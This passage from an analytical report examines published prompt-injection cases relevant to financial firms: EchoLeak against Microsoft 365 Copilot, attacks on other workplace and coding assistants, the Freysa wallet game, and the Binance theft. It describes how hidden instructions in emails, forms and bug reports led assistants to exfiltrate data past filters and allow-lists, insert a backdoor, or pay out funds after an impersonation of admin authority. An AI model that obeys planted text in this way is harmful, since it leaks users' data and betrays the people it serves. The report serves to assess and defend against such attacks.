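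The email's instructions were worded as if for its human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. It stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something related. Copilot then retrieved the email along with the company's own documents, and the model followed the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it in the address of an image that loaded automatically, as in the Halden example.

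Microsoft had already tried to block this route. Copilot removed links to outside websites, and the employee's browser would load images only from approved addresses. Aim Security found a way to write a link that Copilot didn't recognise or remove, and a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass the browser's request on to an outside server.

Brodt and colleagues list EchoLeak as a "zero-click" leak. The employee did not have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question close enough to the email's subject for retrieval to find the email. An attacker could make this more likely by sending a long email that covered many subjects.

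Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak privately, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the details came out, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak counts as a researchers' demonstration with no known loss. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check because the data would have left through a Microsoft service, and a bank's network logs might have shown only a connection to Microsoft.

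EchoLeak is closer than the Bunq case to the kind of loss described in the claim. At a bank, an office assistant like Copilot may be able to read draft ratings and deal documents, and the attacker needs only an analyst's email address, which banks often print on their published research.

A bank could have restricted which files Copilot searched, but only Microsoft could fix how Copilot handled links. A single fix removed the flaw for every customer.

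### Similar flaws in other workplace tools

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 cases, eight of which involve workplace assistants. EchoLeak is one of the eight, and the table shows six of the others. Researchers found all of these, and banks could be using any of the products.

| Product | Published | Where the hostile text was | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | August 2024 | A message in a public channel | Messages from private channels |
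| Microsoft 365 Copilot | August 2024 | An email | Login codes |
| Salesforce Agentforce | July 2025 | A web form for sales enquiries | Customer records |
| Google Gemini Enterprise | December 2025 | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Company data |
| Microsoft Copilot | January 2026 | The address of a link | A continuing leak of data from the user's session |
| Notion AI | January 2026 | An uploaded document | Personnel data |

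Firms deliberately leave several of these routes open to strangers. A lender, for example, wants people to fill in its enquiry form, and its sales staff may well ask an assistant to summarise the replies.

The Salesforce case also shows that a list of approved addresses is a sound defence only if the firm keeps removing those it no longer controls. The assistant could send data only to addresses on such a list, but the registration of one had lapsed, so anyone could buy that address for $5.

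Coding assistants account for another seven cases, all from 2025. In one of them, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a hostile bug report could get GitHub Copilot to add a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a software project, in a change that could get past a human reviewer. A bank that only downloads such software could therefore be exposed even if none of its own models ever receives a hostile instruction.

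Only one of the 36 targets, the cryptocurrency agent Freysa, was a financial product. None was a bank's, insurer's or asset manager's own assistant. The cases are good evidence of weaknesses in tools that financial firms buy, but none involved a financial firm losing its data.

### The $47,000 that Freysa paid out

Brodt and colleagues describe Freysa as the first case in which prompt injection had a real financial impact. Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, and in November 2024 someone used direct injection to get it to transfer the wallet's contents, worth about $47,000.

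Freysa was a public game, played for real money, whose organisers had instructed a model never to release the pot and invited people to get it to do so. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of it went into the pot. The winner posed as someone with administrative authority and told the model that the function for sending money out was the one for accepting money in. The model then used that function to process a supposed contribution, which paid out the whole pot. The transfer wasn't a theft, since the players who lost money had knowingly paid to take part. There was nothing to repair because the organisers had meant the game to have a winner.

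The 482nd message won, so about 0.2% of attempts succeeded. One success was enough to empty the wallet, though a rate that low would be an excellent result for a defence on most benchmarks. The organisers had prohibited payments in the model's instructions but had left the wallet able to pay anyone.

Brodt and colleagues also cite a 2023 case in which a customer got a US car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for a dollar. The dealer didn't hand over the car, so there was no real loss. The chatbot couldn't complete a sale, whereas in Freysa's case the model's decision moved the money directly.

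### The theft from Binance

The Binance theft was a real attack, and far larger. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement. Binance published its first findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. Muncaster (2026) describes them in detail in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, using letters to identify the three engineers whose computers the attackers took over.

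| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | Engineer A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software | Engineer A had wanted to install an AI coding tool |
| September | Engineer B, during a fake job interview, downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware | None |
| 20 October | The attackers used Engineer B's computer to take over those of Engineers A and C | They used an internal Binance AI tool |
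| 29 October | The attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used credentials stolen from Engineer A and ran a script that started the theft | None |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's cryptocurrency wallets. On 29 October, five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, while Binance was still trying to lock its systems. (The headline's figure is in Singapore dollars.) About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen by early November, and Binance said it was repaying all affected customers.

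Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on what the attackers did with the AI tool on 20 October. Muncaster quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". AsiaOne reports only that the attackers used the tool together with the infected computer. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) describes the tool as "hijacked". These descriptions fit at least three kinds of attack.

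The attackers may have used the tool as Engineer B. If it could run commands on colleagues' computers, and Engineer B had permission to use it that way, they could have asked it for what they wanted. That would be misuse of a stolen account. They may instead have altered the tool's software so that it installed malware when other people used it, which would be a conventional software attack even though the tool contained AI. Or they may have planted instructions that the tool later read and followed while working for Engineers A and C, which is the only one of the three possibilities that would clearly be indirect prompt injection.

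Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that permissions were part of the problem, but a company would probably do the same after any of the three attacks. The full answer may never be known. Greig reports that Binance's chief executive said the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder.

Prompt injection is possible but not established, so the theft shouldn't count as a case of it. The criminals used the victim's own AI system in one of several steps. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called that use the only new element. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, didn't require an AI model.

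Some of the coverage overstated AI's role in the theft. Landymore's headline attributes it to employees' "vibe coding", meaning writing software by telling an AI what to build. But the tampered program was Homebrew, which isn't an AI tool, and Binance had replaced the infected computer months before the theft. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but later explains that the tool helped them get into two developers' systems, and that the theft came nine days later and relied on stolen credentials.

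Prompt injection entered the discussion before Binance had mentioned the tool in its findings. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026) used the theft to warn about hostile instructions hidden in business documents, in a column titled *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (roughly, "Record theft of 8.4 trillion won: did it involve AI?"). 이 wrote that nobody had confirmed any use of AI in the attack, but considered AI hacking tools likely. A hurried reader could still conclude that prompt injection caused the theft from Binance.

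Counting the theft would make a great difference to statistics on losses. IBM's average loss from a prompt injection incident was $5.89 million. If that average came from 50 incidents, adding Binance would raise it to

$$\frac{50 \times 5.89 + 6{,}300}{51} \approx 129 \text{ million dollars}$$

Counting a single doubtful case can multiply the apparent cost of prompt injection, but it adds only one firm to the number attacked, so it hardly changes how common the attacks appear to be.

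### How the cases compare

| Case | Who made it public | What entered the context | Known loss | Repair | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunq | Blue41 | A payment description | None | Measures that Blue41 and the bank checked together | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | An email | None | Microsoft changed its servers | Demonstration |
| Freysa | The game's organisers and players | A player's message | $47,000, as a prize | None needed | Contest |
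| Binance | Binance | Unknown | About $6.3 billion, part of it frozen | Binance rebuilt the tool and the wallet system | Theft, with prompt injection not established |

The least harmful cases provide the best evidence about cause. Blue41 and Aim Security wrote the hostile text themselves, watched the model respond, and had strong reasons to publish the details. Binance's investigators had to infer what had happened after the money was missing and many of the traces were gone.

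Both demonstrations also succeeded against products that already had filters, and in both the victim only asked an ordinary question. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have stopped the Copilot leak. Similar training might have helped a Bunq customer, but only if they were willing to distrust a message in the bank's own app.

### Why published cases don't give a rate

Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases span 36 months, an average of one a month, but eight date from August 2025. That cluster probably reflects when researchers publish more than a jump in criminal activity. The two biggest security conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON, take place in August, and many researchers save their findings for then. Johann Rehberger was also publishing flaws in AI products almost daily that month, and four of the eight cases are his.

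The number of published demonstrations depends mostly on what researchers do. If they test *T* systems, find a flaw in a share *q* of them and publish a share *c* of those flaws, then

$$\text{published cases} = T \times q \times c$$

For example, if researchers test 40 banks' assistants, find flaws in half and get permission to publish a quarter of those findings, five cases appear. If they test 80 the next year and the rates stay the same, ten cases appear, even if no criminal attacked a bank in either year.

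Even *q*, the share of tested systems with a flaw, is hard to estimate from published cases. Researchers seldom write up a product that withstood their attacks, and they prefer to write about well-known products and new techniques. The tenth bank assistant to follow instructions hidden in a payment description would attract much less attention than the first, so published cases can become rarer while the flaw becomes more common.

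Counting flaws is also different from counting attacked firms. EchoLeak is one flaw, but it affected a product that thousands of organisations use, and none of them is known to have lost data through it. Counting every exposed bank as a victim could produce a figure well above "nearly half" from this flaw alone, while counting only known losses would give zero.

The obstacles to publishing real attacks are different. A firm that has lost a trading strategy may not want competitors or clients to know. Employees may also keep quiet to protect themselves. Segal notes that someone who downloads malware during a job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job, and he suggests that firms promise in advance not to punish such reports. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. But an employee who broke the rules by pasting a stranger's document into an assistant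 would likewise have to admit it to report an attack.

The lack of confirmed thefts by prompt injection has at least two plausible explanations, and the cases don't show which is right. Such thefts may go unnoticed or unreported, or criminals may rarely need the technique because older ones pay so well. Greig reports an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that suspected North Korean hackers have stolen more than $13 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, with the average reported loss per attack rising from $50 million to $185 million. A group that can make that much with fake recruiters and stolen passwords has little reason to try hiding prompts in payment descriptions, at least until banks' assistants can move money themselves.
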